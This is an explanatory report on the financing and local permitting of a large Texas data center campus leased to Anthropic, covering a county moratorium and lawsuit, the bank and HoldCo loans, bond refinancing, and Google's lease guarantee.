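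On May 12, the commissioners heard nearly four hours of public comment. Residents spoke about water, solar farms that had already changed the landscape, and fires in places with only volunteer fire departments. The commissioners then approved the order 3–2, with Brassell breaking the tie. "I do not want data centers in Hill County," he said, according to The Lakelander. The order stopped new data centers of more than 1,000 square feet, power plants and large battery installations in the parts of the county outside any city for up to 12 months, while officials studied the effects on roads, drainage, groundwater and emergency services.

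The county's lawyer, David Holmes, had advised the commissioners against the moratorium. He said that Texas lets cities impose moratoriums for at most two three-month periods but gives counties no power to impose them. Scotty Hawkins, one of the commissioners who voted no, also wanted to stop data centers but thought the order was illegal. Supporters seem to have known the legal risk. Brassell called the vote a "shot across the bow", meant to push state lawmakers to regulate data centers or let counties do it.

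RCM Hill sued in federal court on May 27. It had contracts to buy more than 800 acres for over $80 million, or about $100,000 an acre, though the county's appraisal district valued most of the land at $7,100 an acre. Only a data center could justify that price, so the company argued that the moratorium had taken its property without compensation. It also pointed to an ERCOT rule that, to stay in Batch Zero, it had to attest by July 10 that it held every discretionary local approval it needed, or that it needed none. The company had relied on a letter from Brassell confirming that the county had no zoning plan and required no building permit, but it could no longer make the attestation with the moratorium in force.

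The complaint quotes Brassell and Holcomb saying during the meeting that the moratorium was illegal. The Lakelander (2026) reports that RCM Hill warned of more than $100 million in potential liability. On June 4 the commissioners unanimously repealed the moratorium. "We tried," said Commissioner Larry Crumpton. Texas Public Radio's *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026) reports that the suit was still active the next day because RCM Hill claimed that the harm had begun as soon as the county adopted the moratorium.

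Brassell still considered the pause a success. In *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit* (Goldenstein, 2026), he said that some of the less desirable projects had left and that the county had gained time to write a replacement.

### What the county can still require

The replacement is a checklist that residents first drafted. Before a developer asks the county for any discretionary approval, such as a road agreement or tax abatement, it must submit a package covering its owners, site plans, water use, air emissions, noise, hazardous materials and emergency plans. It must also notify the neighbors with signs and newspaper notices, and put money in escrow so the county can hire independent engineers to check the package.

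The checklist has a firmer legal basis because it relies on powers that Texas counties have. They can regulate roads, drainage, building in floodplains and the division of land into lots, and they issue permits for septic systems. A county can make a developer repair a road that its trucks have damaged, or refuse a culvert that would flood a neighbor. But it generally cannot forbid a data center because of its noise, water use or effect on the countryside. Cities can do so through zoning, but the Nexus campus is just outside Hubbard's limits. Many developers make the same choice. Of at least 248 data centers planned in Texas, nearly half would be in unincorporated areas, according to *The 8 data centers that could transform one Texas county* (Martinez, Tauber and colleagues, 2026).

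Hill County also considered national fire safety standards, until Greg Brown, who leads one of its emergency services districts, warned that volunteer departments could not meet them and that about five would close within six months. The county is now looking at international building codes it could adapt, and plans to hire a fire marshal.

The pause did not stop work at Hubbard because it exempted projects already under construction, but that might have changed if it had lasted. Nexus was not due to start its second building until June 30, and the order also covered power plants, so the county could have argued that the exemption applied only to work already begun. The repeal came before anyone had to settle that. It is similarly unclear whether the checklist would apply to any further buildings, but it only affects developers who need something from the county, and Nexus no longer wants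 a tax deal.

State politicians may now matter more to the later phases. In July Governor Greg Abbott announced that the developer Diode had dropped a project in Henderson County because it fell short of his standards for data centers (Office of the Texas Governor, *East Texas Data Center Withdraws After Falling Short Of Governor Abbott's Standards*, 2026). Other operators publicly committed to the standards in August (Patel, *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards*, 2026). It is unclear whether those standards, or the state's August pause on approvals, apply to a campus already under construction. Bringing its own power may help Nexus in either case. NRG's chief executive, Robert Gaudette, argued that his company's approach of adding customer-backed generating capacity would thrive under tighter rules (Martucci, *NRG nears 1.2-GW hyperscaler deal amid Texas data center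 pause*, 2026).

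## How is the construction paid for?

Nexus is building the first phase mostly with borrowed money. Banks are lending about $15 billion and private lenders about $1.3 billion, while shareholders have put in an undisclosed amount. The bank loan is temporary, and Nexus may replace it with high-yield bonds, which pay more interest because the borrower is more likely to default. As of early December 2026, no known report describes a sale of these bonds.

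### The first money

A developer has to spend a lot on land, engineers and equipment deposits before any bank will lend large sums. Nexus paid for this stage with the equity from Transition Equity Partners and two loans from Eagle Point.

The amount of equity matters to later lenders because shareholders lose their money before lenders do. If the owners had supplied 10% of the total funding, they would have put in about $1.8 billion alongside the $16.3 billion of debt. Transition Equity Partners calls itself a "mid-market" firm, and such firms usually make much smaller investments. So either Nexus has other large shareholders or its equity is probably below 10%. A small share of equity would not be unusual in this market. Octus' *Anthropic-Linked Nexus Data Centers Lining Up Roughly $15B in Bridge Financing* mentions another developer, Yondr, which was preparing a bond of about $715 million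 to cover a high share of its project's cost.

Eagle Point first planned to lend $150 million against the Hubbard land, or about $52,000 an acre. Most of RCM Hill's site near Hillsboro was appraised at $7,100 an acre. The Hubbard land may be worth more or less than that, but as ranch land it would almost certainly not have covered the loan, so Eagle Point was betting that somebody would want a data center there.

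Octus cites a Securities and Exchange Commission filing that lists a loan to Nexus Apex Holdings at the end of 2025, with an interest rate of three-month SOFR plus 11 percentage points. SOFR, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, measures what banks and funds pay to borrow cash overnight against US government debt. Lenders use it to set variable interest rates, and the three-month version fixes the rate for three months at a time. If SOFR were 4%, Nexus would pay 15% a year, or $22.5 million on a loan of $150 million.

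Project Finance International's *DC deals go short* reports that Morgan Stanley agreed to lend Core Scientific, another data center developer, an initial $500 million for one year at SOFR plus 2.5%. Nexus's rate was 8.5 percentage points higher, which would add almost $13 million a year in interest on $150 million. Core Scientific was already running data centers, while Nexus had never opened one and may not yet have had a tenant.

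Eagle Point announced its second loan in March 2026. It called the two loans "asset-backed" and credited a team that specializes in equipment finance, so the security may have included gas engines as well as land. A lender can move engines and sell them to another developer, which makes them better security than land in that respect. If the HoldCo loan is one of the four Eagle Point financings that Van der Walt counted, there is another that neither company seems to have announced.

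Money from the banks probably repaid these early loans. Both loans were "senior secured", meaning Eagle Point had the first claim on the assets backing them, and banks lending $15 billion would normally insist on having that claim themselves. No known source confirms the repayment.

### The bank loan

The bank package consists of a $14 billion bridge loan and a revolving credit line, according to Reuters' July report, which Tolomia relays. By subtraction, the credit line would be about $1 billion. A revolving credit line lets a borrower draw money, repay it and draw it again up to a limit. The borrower usually pays a small fee on any unused amount. A builder might use one to pay a supplier a few weeks before the next part of its main loan arrives.

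Nexus will draw the loan in stages as it reaches construction milestones, according to Zhitong Finance's *Rumor has it that the syndicate led by Damo plans to divest* (2026), a Chinese news service's account of the August reporting. A milestone might be a finished foundation or the delivery of a batch of engines. In most loans of this kind, an engineer working for the banks checks the work before they release more money. Lending in stages leaves the banks with less at stake if the project stops early, and Nexus pays interest only on what it has drawn.

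Even so, the interest adds up, because the campus will earn no rent until a building opens. If Nexus draws the $14 billion evenly over two years at 7% interest, its average balance would be $7 billion and the interest would total about $1 billion. Developers usually borrow this money as part of the construction loan, so about that much of the package may go to interest.

Banks use short bridge loans for projects like this partly because they cannot hold much more of the debt. *High yield bond markets ride the data center boom*, an article by White & Case, a law firm that works on such deals, says project finance lenders are already at their limit with the leading developers. Some lenders told Project Finance International that they feared data centers would fill their whole loan books, and those who tried to sell loans to other investors were finding few buyers. 董 reports that several large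 banks had spent months looking for buyers for more than $50 billion of construction debt on data centers leased to Oracle. With a bridge loan, the banks earn fees for getting the project started and then, if the bonds sell, pass most of the risk to bond investors.

### The HoldCo loan and the decision to build

The HoldCo loan filled the gap between what the banks would lend and what the first phase needed. Filling it with equity would have required the owners to put in more of their own money or sell part of the company to new shareholders. A HoldCo loan costs more than senior debt but leaves ownership unchanged.

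The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic德州数据中心获13亿私募贷，规模一年翻近9倍* (2026) describes a $150 million loan that grew almost ninefold in a year, to nearly a tenth of all the money Eagle Point manages. The comparison counts other investors' money as Eagle Point's and omits that the kind of risk changed. Eagle Point would have had the first claim on the land in the original plan, but it now ranks behind $15 billion of bank debt. However, the project now has a tenant and a guarantor.

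At the end of July, nobody had disclosed a signed agreement for the bank loan, according to BTW Media. By August 20 the HoldCo loan had closed (the parties had signed it and met its conditions), according to a statement that Bloomberg saw. Eagle Point said this completed the first phase's funding and allowed Nexus to make its final investment decision.

No bank seems to have announced that the $15 billion loan also closed, but the HoldCo lenders had little reason to go ahead without it. The final terms may differ from those reported in July. The split between the bridge loan and the credit line comes from the July talks, and the August reports give only the total.

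The final investment decision came more than seven months after the stated start of work on the first building. Until then, Nexus was building without enough money to finish. If the bank talks had failed, its shareholders and Eagle Point would have owned or held claims on a partly built campus. Jennifer Powers of Eagle Point called reaching the decision in under a year "truly remarkable". Nexus did so partly by starting construction early.

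### Who is repaid first?

In many data center bond deals, the tenant's rent never goes directly to the developer. White & Case describe a "lockbox", an account in which an independent trustee receives the rent and sets money aside for debt payments first. Whatever the exact accounts at Hubbard, the rent probably covers running costs first, then goes to the senior lenders, the HoldCo lenders and the owners, in that order.

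This example uses illustrative numbers for one year. The finished campus earns $1.6 billion in rent and spends $200 million on maintenance, staff, insurance and property tax, while Anthropic pays for gas separately. The $15 billion of senior debt costs 7% a year, or $1,050 million, and the $1.3 billion HoldCo loan costs 12%, or $156 million. No debt is repaid that year. The second column shows the same year with rent 20% lower.

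| Illustrative, in $ million | Full rent | Rent 20% lower |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | 1,600 | 1,280 |
| Operating costs | 200 | 200 |
| Left after operating costs | 1,400 | 1,080 |
| Senior interest paid (1,050 due) | 1,050 | 1,050 |
| HoldCo interest paid (156 due) | 156 | 30 |
| Left for the owners | 194 | 0 |

In this example, if rent falls by a fifth, the senior lenders are still paid in full, the HoldCo lenders get less than a fifth of their interest, and the owners get nothing. The owners' income disappears once rent falls by 12%, and the senior lenders are no longer paid in full once it falls by 22%. Between those two points, the HoldCo lenders bear the whole shortfall in debt payments.

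Leases normally fix the rent, so a 20% drop would probably mean the tenant had missed payments or part of the campus had opened late. Google's guarantee is meant to cover missed payments. If the rent came from four equal leases and one started a year late, that year's rent would be 25% lower, and even the senior lenders would be $50 million short.

The example understates the risk to the HoldCo lenders because it includes only interest. If the project company also had to repay 1% of its senior debt each year, it would owe another $150 million annually. The owners would then keep only $44 million in a normal year, and the HoldCo lenders would receive nothing in the bad year.

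Bond buyers may also ask for a share of the surplus. White & Case reports that data center borrowers must often offer to buy back bonds with half of their spare cash before paying dividends. In the year with full rent, this requirement would set aside $175 million of the $350 million left after senior interest. The other $175 million would cover the HoldCo interest with only $19 million to spare. The HoldCo lenders presumably tried to negotiate an exception, since any money that reaches them must first leave the project company as a dividend or similar payment.

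### Why did $5 billion become $16 billion?

The two figures measure slightly different things. The March figure was a minimum estimate of the first phase's cost. According to Coinlive's summary, the Financial Times reported that the phase "could exceed $5 billion". The August figure is the amount of debt. It excludes the shareholders' money but includes a credit line that Nexus may never fully use and probably the interest during construction. These differences might explain a few billion dollars, but the gap is about $11 billion.

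The rest must come from a larger first phase or from higher costs. The March figures work out to about $10 million per megawatt, which the $16 billion matches only if the gas plant's full capacity is the right measure:

| Capacity | Megawatts | $16 billion per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| First phase, as reported in March | 500 | $32 million |
| Whole campus, as reported in December 2025 | 600 | $27 million |
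| Power reaching the computers, estimated | 900 | $18 million |
| Power the site draws, estimated | 1,100 | $15 million |
| Gas plant's generating capacity | 1,600 | $10 million |

The five Fluidstack projects that Epoch AI studied had about $10.6 million of debt per megawatt of computing capacity. If Hubbard were still a 500 MW project, its debt per megawatt would be three times as high, which five months of rising building costs could not explain.

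The power plant alone doesn't explain the difference either, even if the March estimate left it out. A 500 MW campus with the same share of capacity in reserve as the plan described in July would need about 730 MW of generators. If a gas plant costs roughly $2 million per megawatt, an assumed figure, that would add about $1.5 billion and bring the March estimate to $6.5 billion, less than half of what Nexus borrowed.

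So most of the increase must come from a larger first phase. That may not mean Nexus enlarged the campus, because the plan for four buildings is older than the $5 billion figure. If each building accounts for 400 MW of the gas plant, the March phase of 500 MW covered only a little more than one building. Nexus may have intended to build one or two buildings at a time, then decided to finance them all together once Anthropic had leased them. Eagle Point still used the name "first phase" in August, but that is little evidence of whether the phase's contents had changed.

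Higher prices for labor, electrical equipment or engines may also have raised costs. Excluding $3.2 billion for a 1.6 GW gas plant, Hubbard's debt comes to about $14 million per megawatt of computing capacity, a third more than the Fluidstack projects borrowed. This figure relies on a rough estimate of 900 MW for the computers. The Fluidstack developers may also have put in more equity, which would make their debt smaller relative to their costs.

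Nexus has not published a budget, so it is unclear how much of the money is for the power plant, how much is a reserve for overruns, and whether the loans cover all four buildings or just the two in the state register. At $10 million per megawatt, the 7.7 GW that the site might one day hold would cost about $77 billion.

### Replacing the bank loan

Octus' source expected bonds or loans to replace the bridge loan in the fall of 2026. 董, citing the Financial Times' August report, writes that the banks planned several bond sales and might also place some of the debt in the leveraged loan market. Leveraged loans are loans to riskier borrowers that banks arrange and then sell to investment funds, usually with an interest rate that moves with the market. TNW, citing Bloomberg, wrote only that Nexus "may" sell high-yield bonds later in the year and would need a credit rating to do so.

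The rating matters because many insurers and funds have rules about the grades they can buy. Bonds below BBB− on S&P's scale are speculative grade, also called high-yield or junk. The Financial Times' sources expected the Hubbard bonds to be speculative grade despite Google's support, because the guarantee starts only when the data center is complete. Until then, bondholders would bear the risk of delays and cost overruns.

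The gas plant makes the bonds harder to rate and price. Investors have to judge a data center and a power station at once, and trouble with either could stop the rent. 董 mentions a Meta project called Walleye, which also has its own power supply and had to pay investors a higher yield because of it. The rating might improve after completion, when the construction risk is gone and the guarantee is in force, and Nexus could then try to refinance at a lower rate.

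Nexus has good reasons to sell the bonds in several parts. A bond brings in all its money on the day of the sale, but Nexus will spend the money over about two years. If it sold $5 billion of bonds at 7% and held the cash at 4% until it was needed, it would lose $150 million a year on the difference. It might also be hard to find buyers for $15 billion of bonds at once.

That market has grown quickly. Sales of high-yield bonds for AI infrastructure in the United States reached $26.6 billion in the first four months of 2026, more than twice the total for all of 2025, according to PitchBook figures cited by White & Case. The largest sale, in April, raised $5.7 billion for two data centers in Indiana that Fluidstack will lease, and Google is guaranteeing the lease. Investors asked for more than three times as many bonds as were on offer. That demand is encouraging for Nexus, because Google also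 guarantees its tenant's payments. But $15 billion would be more than two and a half times the size of the Indiana sale and more than half the value of all the bonds sold in those four months.

Nexus is also competing for investors with much stronger borrowers. Zawya reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that AI-related borrowing worldwide would reach nearly $570 billion in 2026, of which almost $236 billion had been borrowed by the end of May. Most of the big technology companies' bonds are investment grade, so some buyers of their debt could not buy Hubbard's anyway. But Zhitong Finance reports that by the summer investors had started to demand noticeably higher yields even on ten-year bonds from Alphabet and Meta, and that six of the largest companies had already sold about $244 billion of bonds in 2026, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025.

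Morgan Stanley has arranged deals like this before, though much smaller ones. In December 2025 it led a sale of $1.28 billion in five-year bonds for a data center in Abernathy, Texas, in which Fluidstack is a partner, according to Bloomberg's *Morgan Stanley Offers More Junk Debt for Google-Tied Project* (2025). Octus reports that the bank also led a financing of about $5.5 billion for the data center company Crusoe, made up of a credit line and a bridge loan that bonds are expected to replace. If Nexus sold five-year bonds and repaid little of them before they came due, it would have to refinance again in the early 2030s, probably while Anthropic's leases were still running.

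### Would the bonds be affordable?

Interest rates on this kind of debt fell in the first half of 2026. *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026) reports that the developer Applied Digital sold $1.59 billion of high-yield bonds in June for a data center that CoreWeave will use, paying 7%, down from 10% the previous November. The same week, Cipher Digital offered $810 million of bonds at 6.25% for a site in West Texas (Stanciuc, 2026, *Cipher Digital raises $810 million in junk bonds*). Cipher had a 15-year lease with Amazon, one of the safest tenants available, so Nexus would probably have had to pay more.

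Each percentage point of interest on $15 billion costs $150 million a year. In the illustrative year above, the project has $1,400 million left after operating costs. It could pay 6.25% on its senior debt ($938 million) or 7% ($1,050 million), but at 10% the interest would be $1,500 million, more than the project has. The real rent could be higher or lower than the example assumes, and it may be adjustable for the cost of the debt. But if the rent is fixed, a project that works at June's borrowing costs could fail at those of the previous November.

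This also makes it doubtful that price is the main reason to move to bonds. 董 cites the Financial Times as saying that bonds raise money faster and more cheaply than bank loans. But if SOFR were 4%, Morgan Stanley's loan to Core Scientific would cost 6.5%, within the range of rates on the June bonds. One loan to a different company is weak evidence, but the larger benefits for Nexus are probably that bonds last longer than a bridge loan and that bond investors have more money to lend.

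By the fall the market had turned again. In September The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* described bond investors as getting tougher on lower-rated borrowers. CleanSpark, a data center developer, had to offer them large concessions even though its customer, Meta, is one of the world's richest companies. A deal closer to Hubbard's followed in October, with $5 billion of debt for an Anthropic-linked project in Norway. DiMauro and Hoffman (2026), in *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*, saw the deal's high interest rates and a provision tied to credit ratings as signs of nervous lenders.

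Texas paused approvals for grid connections in August. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke advised investors in power plants and grid equipment for large data centers to assess how the pause affected them, and told developers to check what their contracts say about changes in the law and missed milestones. The Hubbard campus makes its own power, so the pause may have little effect on it, though a bond buyer would still want a lawyer to confirm that.

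As of early December 2026, no known report describes a bond sale for Hubbard, a credit rating for the project or a leveraged loan to replace part of the bridge loan. A sale of the whole $15 billion very probably has not happened, because it would have been by far the largest of its kind and the financial press had been following the project since March. A small private sale could have escaped notice. The delay could have reasons other than a failed attempt to sell bonds. Nexus may not have drawn much of the bridge loan yet, since both buildings in the state register are still more than ten months from completion, and it may prefer to wait for lower rates. It can wait only until the bridge loan is due, and neither Nexus nor the banks have published that date.

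## What has Google promised, and how does that make borrowing cheaper?

Google has most likely promised to pay Anthropic's rent and power bills at Hubbard if Anthropic does not. This promise is narrower than the guarantee of Nexus's loans that some reports describe. Lenders charge less when a company as rich as Google guarantees the rent, and bonds sold in 2026 suggest a saving of very roughly $100 million to $250 million a year on $14 billion of debt. The Hubbard contract has not been published, so the best guide to its terms is what Alphabet, Google's parent company, has disclosed about its other guarantees.

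### Three accounts of Google's role

The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that Alphabet would make construction loans to Nexus, according to Particle.news' *Google Poised to Finance Anthropic-Leased $5 Billion Texas Data Center*. Several banks were also competing to fund the first phase, so Google would have been one of several lenders.

By late July, Google had guaranteed billions of dollars of Anthropic's lease and power payments, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Newsquawk's *Banks in talks to lend USD 15bln for Anthropic data centre*. Reuters reported that the guarantee covered four leases and the power-purchase agreements linked to them, which are long-term contracts to buy electricity from the gas plant on the site. In August, Bloomberg reported that Google had agreed to guarantee the senior debt, a claim 凤凰网 attributes to people familiar with the deal.

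These arrangements would expose the banks to very different risks. If Google made a construction loan, the banks would have less to fund, but they would have no claim on Google if the project failed. Google would be another creditor with a claim on the same campus, and its loan would reduce the banks' losses only if Google had agreed to be repaid after them.

If Google guarantees the leases and power contracts, it would pay Nexus any rent that Anthropic owes but doesn't pay, and Nexus would use the money to pay the banks. This protects the banks from a tenant that stops paying, but from little else. For example, if a building is late and the rent on it has not started, Anthropic has not missed a payment, so Google owes nothing.

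A guarantee of the senior debt would be much stronger, because the banks could demand money from Google whenever Nexus missed a loan payment, whatever the reason.

| Would Google have to pay if... | Google only lends to Nexus | Google guarantees leases and power contracts | Google guarantees senior debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic stops paying rent? | No | Yes | Yes, if Nexus then misses a loan payment |
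| a building opens a year late? | No | No | Yes, if Nexus then misses a loan payment |
| Nexus cannot replace the bridge loan when it comes due? | No | No | Yes |

The last column is based on the assumption that the guarantee covers the whole loan from the first day. If the guarantee started only when the campus was complete, the banks would still bear the risk of delay.

### Which account is best supported?

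The July account is the most convincing. It is the most detailed, giving a number of leases and mentioning the power contracts separately, and three large news organizations reported the guarantee within about a day of each other. They may have shared sources, but the account also fits how Alphabet describes its other guarantees. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), for the quarter that ended in June, lists agreements to "backstop certain payment obligations relating to data centers". If the other party defaults, Alphabet can take over the lease. That right makes more sense for a company that has guaranteed rent than for one that has guaranteed a loan.

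Bloomberg's report came later, so it may reflect terms that changed before the parties signed. But that would mean Google took on a much wider risk only three weeks after a source had described Google's support as the least the banks would accept.

The phrase "guarantee the senior debt" is more likely shorthand. TNW, relaying Bloomberg, also writes that Google has backstopped "debt payments" at other data centers, and the best-known of those deals are guarantees of rent. Stanciuc uses similar shorthand in describing a $5.7 billion bond sale in April as backed by "Google-leased data centres". The tenant is Fluidstack, and Google is only the guarantor, according to InforCapital.

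Describing Google's promise as a guarantee of the debt is also close to the truth once a campus is open. At Lake Mariner in western New York, Google guaranteed $3.2 billion of rent, according to The Next Web's *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (2026). TeraWulf, the developer, borrowed the same amount in a bond sale described in Bloomberg's *‘Google Backstop’ Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025). When the guaranteed rent matches the debt, a banker could easily use that shorthand. The difference between guaranteeing rent and guaranteeing debt matters when a project is late or the owner has to repay a large sum at once.

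The March account is harder to reconcile with the others because no later report describes Google lending to Nexus. Octus mentioned construction financing in the summer, but it was repeating the March story. The plan may have changed. By July Nexus needed about three times as much money, and a guarantee let Google support a loan of that size without paying out any cash. Or the Financial Times' sources may have used "financing" loosely, to include help in getting loans from others.

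### What happens if Anthropic misses a payment?

Suppose the campus is open and Anthropic owes $1.6 billion a year in rent, the illustrative figure used earlier, under four equal leases, or about $33 million a month on each. One month, it misses the payment on one lease. The first steps below are usual in commercial leases, and the later ones follow Alphabet's description of its guarantees. The Hubbard contract may differ on any of these steps.

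Nexus sends Anthropic a written notice that the rent is overdue. Anthropic then has a short time to pay, often a few days. If it still doesn't pay, it is in default, and Nexus can demand the $33 million from Google. The banks have probably made Nexus sign this right over to them as security, so they can make the demand themselves. Google's payment goes where the rent would have gone, and the lenders receive their interest on time. Google can then try to recover the $33 million from Anthropic.

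Google would not want to repeat this every month for years without using the building. After a default, Alphabet can take over the lease and use the space itself or sublet it. Jordan Chalfin, head of technology research at the credit research firm CreditSights, said in an interview relayed by Longport that a takeover would give Google scarce computing capacity. At Hubbard, Google would presumably also need the power contracts, since the buildings depend on the gas plant next to them.

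Alphabet can also end one of its guarantees with a single termination payment, under certain conditions or after a set period. Lenders would want this payment to cover at least the outstanding debt, because they would be giving up years of guaranteed rent. If the Hubbard contract has such a term, that could be another reason for Bloomberg's description.

The guarantee would matter most if Anthropic went bankrupt. A bankrupt company in the United States can walk away from a lease, and the law limits the landlord's claim for future rent to one year's rent or the rent for 15% of the remaining term, whichever is greater, up to three years' rent. If ten years remained at $1.6 billion a year, Anthropic would have owed $16 billion, but Nexus could claim only about $2.4 billion for future rent, plus anything already overdue. Nexus would also have to share Anthropic's assets with other creditors.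 The limit usually doesn't protect a guarantor that isn't bankrupt itself, so Google would still owe whatever it had promised.

Google's earlier deals went through an intermediary. In many of them, Fluidstack rents the building, fills it with TPUs and sells the computing to Anthropic, according to 张 in *谷歌表外担保规模9个月涨6倍至438亿美元，用“财务兜底”换TPU芯片订单*, which relays reporting by The Information. Google pays if Fluidstack defaults, and its executives also consider that Anthropic could fail and leave Fluidstack unable to pay rent. At Hubbard, Anthropic is the direct tenant. This removes the risk of Fluidstack getting into trouble on its own, but it also means there is no intermediary that might find another customer for the space.

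### How far does the promise go?

One unnamed source said Google guaranteed only the minimum the banks needed to complete the financing, according to 第一财经's *谷歌担保背书 Anthropic得州数据中心正洽谈融资150 亿美元* (2026). The source may have wanted to make Google's risk sound small, but the claim is what one would expect, since a guarantor has no reason to promise more than the lenders ask for.

The minimum could be well below the full rent. In the illustrative year used earlier, the senior lenders are paid in full as long as Nexus receives at least 78% of the rent, or $1,250 million. If Google guaranteed only that much and Anthropic paid nothing, the senior lenders would still be paid in full, but nothing would be left for the HoldCo lenders and the owners. So the banks' minimum may be of little use to Eagle Point.

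Google's support is also limited in timing. The Financial Times reported in August that it begins only when the data center is complete. This seems to be Google's normal practice. According to 张, Google had guaranteed leases at about ten projects with 2.4 GW of capacity by the summer, and none of the guarantees had taken effect because the projects were unfinished. Hubbard has four leases, so the guarantee could start separately for each building or only when the last one opens. The lenders would much prefer separate starts, because the last building may open more than a year after the second.

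The promise may also end before Anthropic's contracts do. Alphabet reported in July that its data center guarantees had up to 15 years left. Anthropic has disclosed initial terms of 20 years for some of its dedicated power and data center arrangements, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). If Hubbard is one of these, Anthropic could be the only company responsible for the last five years of payments. That would encourage lenders to insist on repayment within 15 years, while Google's promise still applies.

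Some of Anthropic's planned sites rely on their own gas plants, and Anthropic has agreed to pay for the fuel with no upper limit on the cost, Global Data Center Hub reports. The description fits Hubbard, although the newsletter does not link it to any particular site. If Google guaranteed that kind of power contract, a default by Anthropic would probably reduce the fuel bill, because idle computers use little electricity and the plant would burn less gas. That would limit Google's exposure to a sharp rise in gas prices. The larger cost would be the fixed charge that pays for the plant whether it runs or not. Google would face the full fuel bill only if it or a new tenant kept the computers running, in which case it would get some use from the power.

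Nobody has reported the size of the guarantee beyond "billions of dollars". Alphabet's maximum exposure on its signed data center guarantees was $43.8 billion at the end of June, or about $18 million per megawatt across the 2.4 GW at the ten projects. At that rate, Hubbard's estimated 900 MW of computing capacity would need a guarantee of about $16 billion, close to the amount of senior debt. This is only a rough estimate because individual guarantees vary widely. The Next Web lists one of $7 billion at River Bend in Louisiana and one of $1.4 billion in Texas.

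In Alphabet's next quarterly report, signed guarantees totaled $48.0 billion at the end of September, according to Sean (2026), in *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B*. That is only $4.2 billion more than in June, even though Nexus completed its financing in August. Unless other guarantees shrank, the increase is too small to include a new $16 billion guarantee for Hubbard. Google may have signed the guarantee before July, which would fit the Journal's statement that Google "has provided" guarantees. The guarantee could also be much smaller than $16 billion, or it could be part of another $27.7 billion that Alphabet has promised but not yet signed, of which $10 billion is for a different venture. Alphabet reports its support for energy projects separately from its data center guarantees, so the power contracts may not be in either figure.

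BTW Media points out that nobody has published the guarantee's exclusions or what happens to it if the campus is delayed. It also asks whether Google would have to fix only missed payments or other failures by Anthropic too. A tenant can also break a lease by, for example, letting its insurance lapse.

### Why take a share of the project?

Tolomia reports that Google was expected to receive about 20% of the data center and power project in return for its support. Guarantors more commonly charge a yearly fee, a percentage of the amount they guarantee. At a hypothetical rate of 1%, a $15 billion guarantee would earn Google $150 million a year.

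Nexus has good reason to avoid paying Google a fee. The campus earns nothing until a building opens, so Nexus would have to borrow to pay any fee due before then. If Google took a share in the project instead, Nexus would pay it nothing during construction, and afterwards Google would receive money only if some was left over for the owners.

Google's 20% stake looks cheap for Nexus in the illustrative year. After paying the senior and HoldCo interest, the owners have $194 million left, of which Google would get $39 million and the other owners $155 million. The senior debt in that example has a 7% interest rate. Without Google, the other owners would keep all of the profit but pay more interest, and they would be left with the same $155 million if the senior rate were about 7.26%. So the guarantee leaves them better off if it lowers the rate by more than about a quarter of a percentage point.

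That calculation covers only one year's income, and most of the stake's value may come much later. Once Nexus has repaid its debts, the owners will have a campus and a power plant with no lenders to pay. Google would also gain if Nexus refinanced at a lower rate or sold the project at a profit. A fee would give Google none of these gains. Since the stake's $39 million a year is far less than the $150 million from the hypothetical fee, Google presumably expects the project to become much more valuable.

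The drawback is that the stake would lose value just when Google needed the money. If Anthropic stopped paying and no other tenant wanted the space, Google would have to cover the rent while owning part of a struggling project. With fees, it would at least keep what it had already collected. Taking equity therefore makes most sense if Google thinks a default is unlikely, or thinks it could make good use of the buildings itself.

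A stake can also lower the cost of ending a guarantee. If Alphabet ends one with a termination payment, equity or cash from the other parties may offset part of that payment. Shareholders often have the right to see a project's accounts and vote on major decisions, which would help a guarantor spot trouble early. It is not known whether Google would have those rights at Hubbard.

Google took a different form of equity in earlier deals. 张 reports that some developers gave it warrants, which are rights to buy a company's shares at a set price. Several of these developers, such as TeraWulf and Hut 8, are former cryptocurrency miners whose shares trade on a stock exchange, so Google can easily value the warrants and sell any shares it buys with them. Nexus is private, and a share of the project itself gives Google a more direct claim on the rent from Hubbard.

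No known report confirms that Google has received the stake. It is also unclear whether the stake would cover only the first phase or later phases too. The difference could be large if Nexus builds on the rest of the land.

### How much interest could the guarantee save?

Nexus will get most of the benefit when it replaces its $14 billion bridge loan with longer-term debt. The best evidence of the saving comes from bonds other data center developers have sold. The table shows the yearly interest on $14 billion at those bonds' rates, with Alphabet's own bonds for comparison.

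| Borrower and date of sale | Company behind the rent | Interest rate | Yearly interest on $14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, early 2026 (average) | None; Alphabet's own debt | 4.80% | $672 million |
| Meridian Arc HoldCo, April 2026 | Fluidstack, with Google's guarantee | 6.25% | $875 million |
| Cipher Digital, June 2026 | Amazon | 6.25% | $875 million |
| Fleet Data Centers, May 2026 | Reportedly Nvidia | 6.5% | $910 million |
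| Applied Digital, June 2026 | CoreWeave | 7% | $980 million |

Meridian Arc HoldCo is the joint venture behind the Indiana bonds described earlier. Its notes are secured by the project and come due in 2031, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Meridian Arc HoldCo's US$5.7 Billion Senior Secured Notes Offering* (2026). The Fleet figures come from Doolpa's *Fleet Data Centers Closes $4.6B Senior Secured Notes* (2026), which is a weaker source.

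CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, is more likely to miss payments than Google or Amazon. If Nexus could borrow at 6.25% with Google's guarantee and at 7% without it, the guarantee would save $105 million a year. But without the guarantee, a first-time developer with a young company as its tenant might have to pay more than 7%. Stanciuc estimates that smaller data center developers pay 6% to 8%, and at 8% the guarantee would save $245 million a year.

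Rijo reported that the notes financing Anthropic's chips through Broadcom carry 9% interest, so an even higher rate is possible. Measured against that rate, the saving would be $385 million a year. But chips lose value much faster than buildings, so lenders would probably charge more for chip debt even with the same company paying. The true figure for Hubbard is probably closer to the 7% or 8% estimate.

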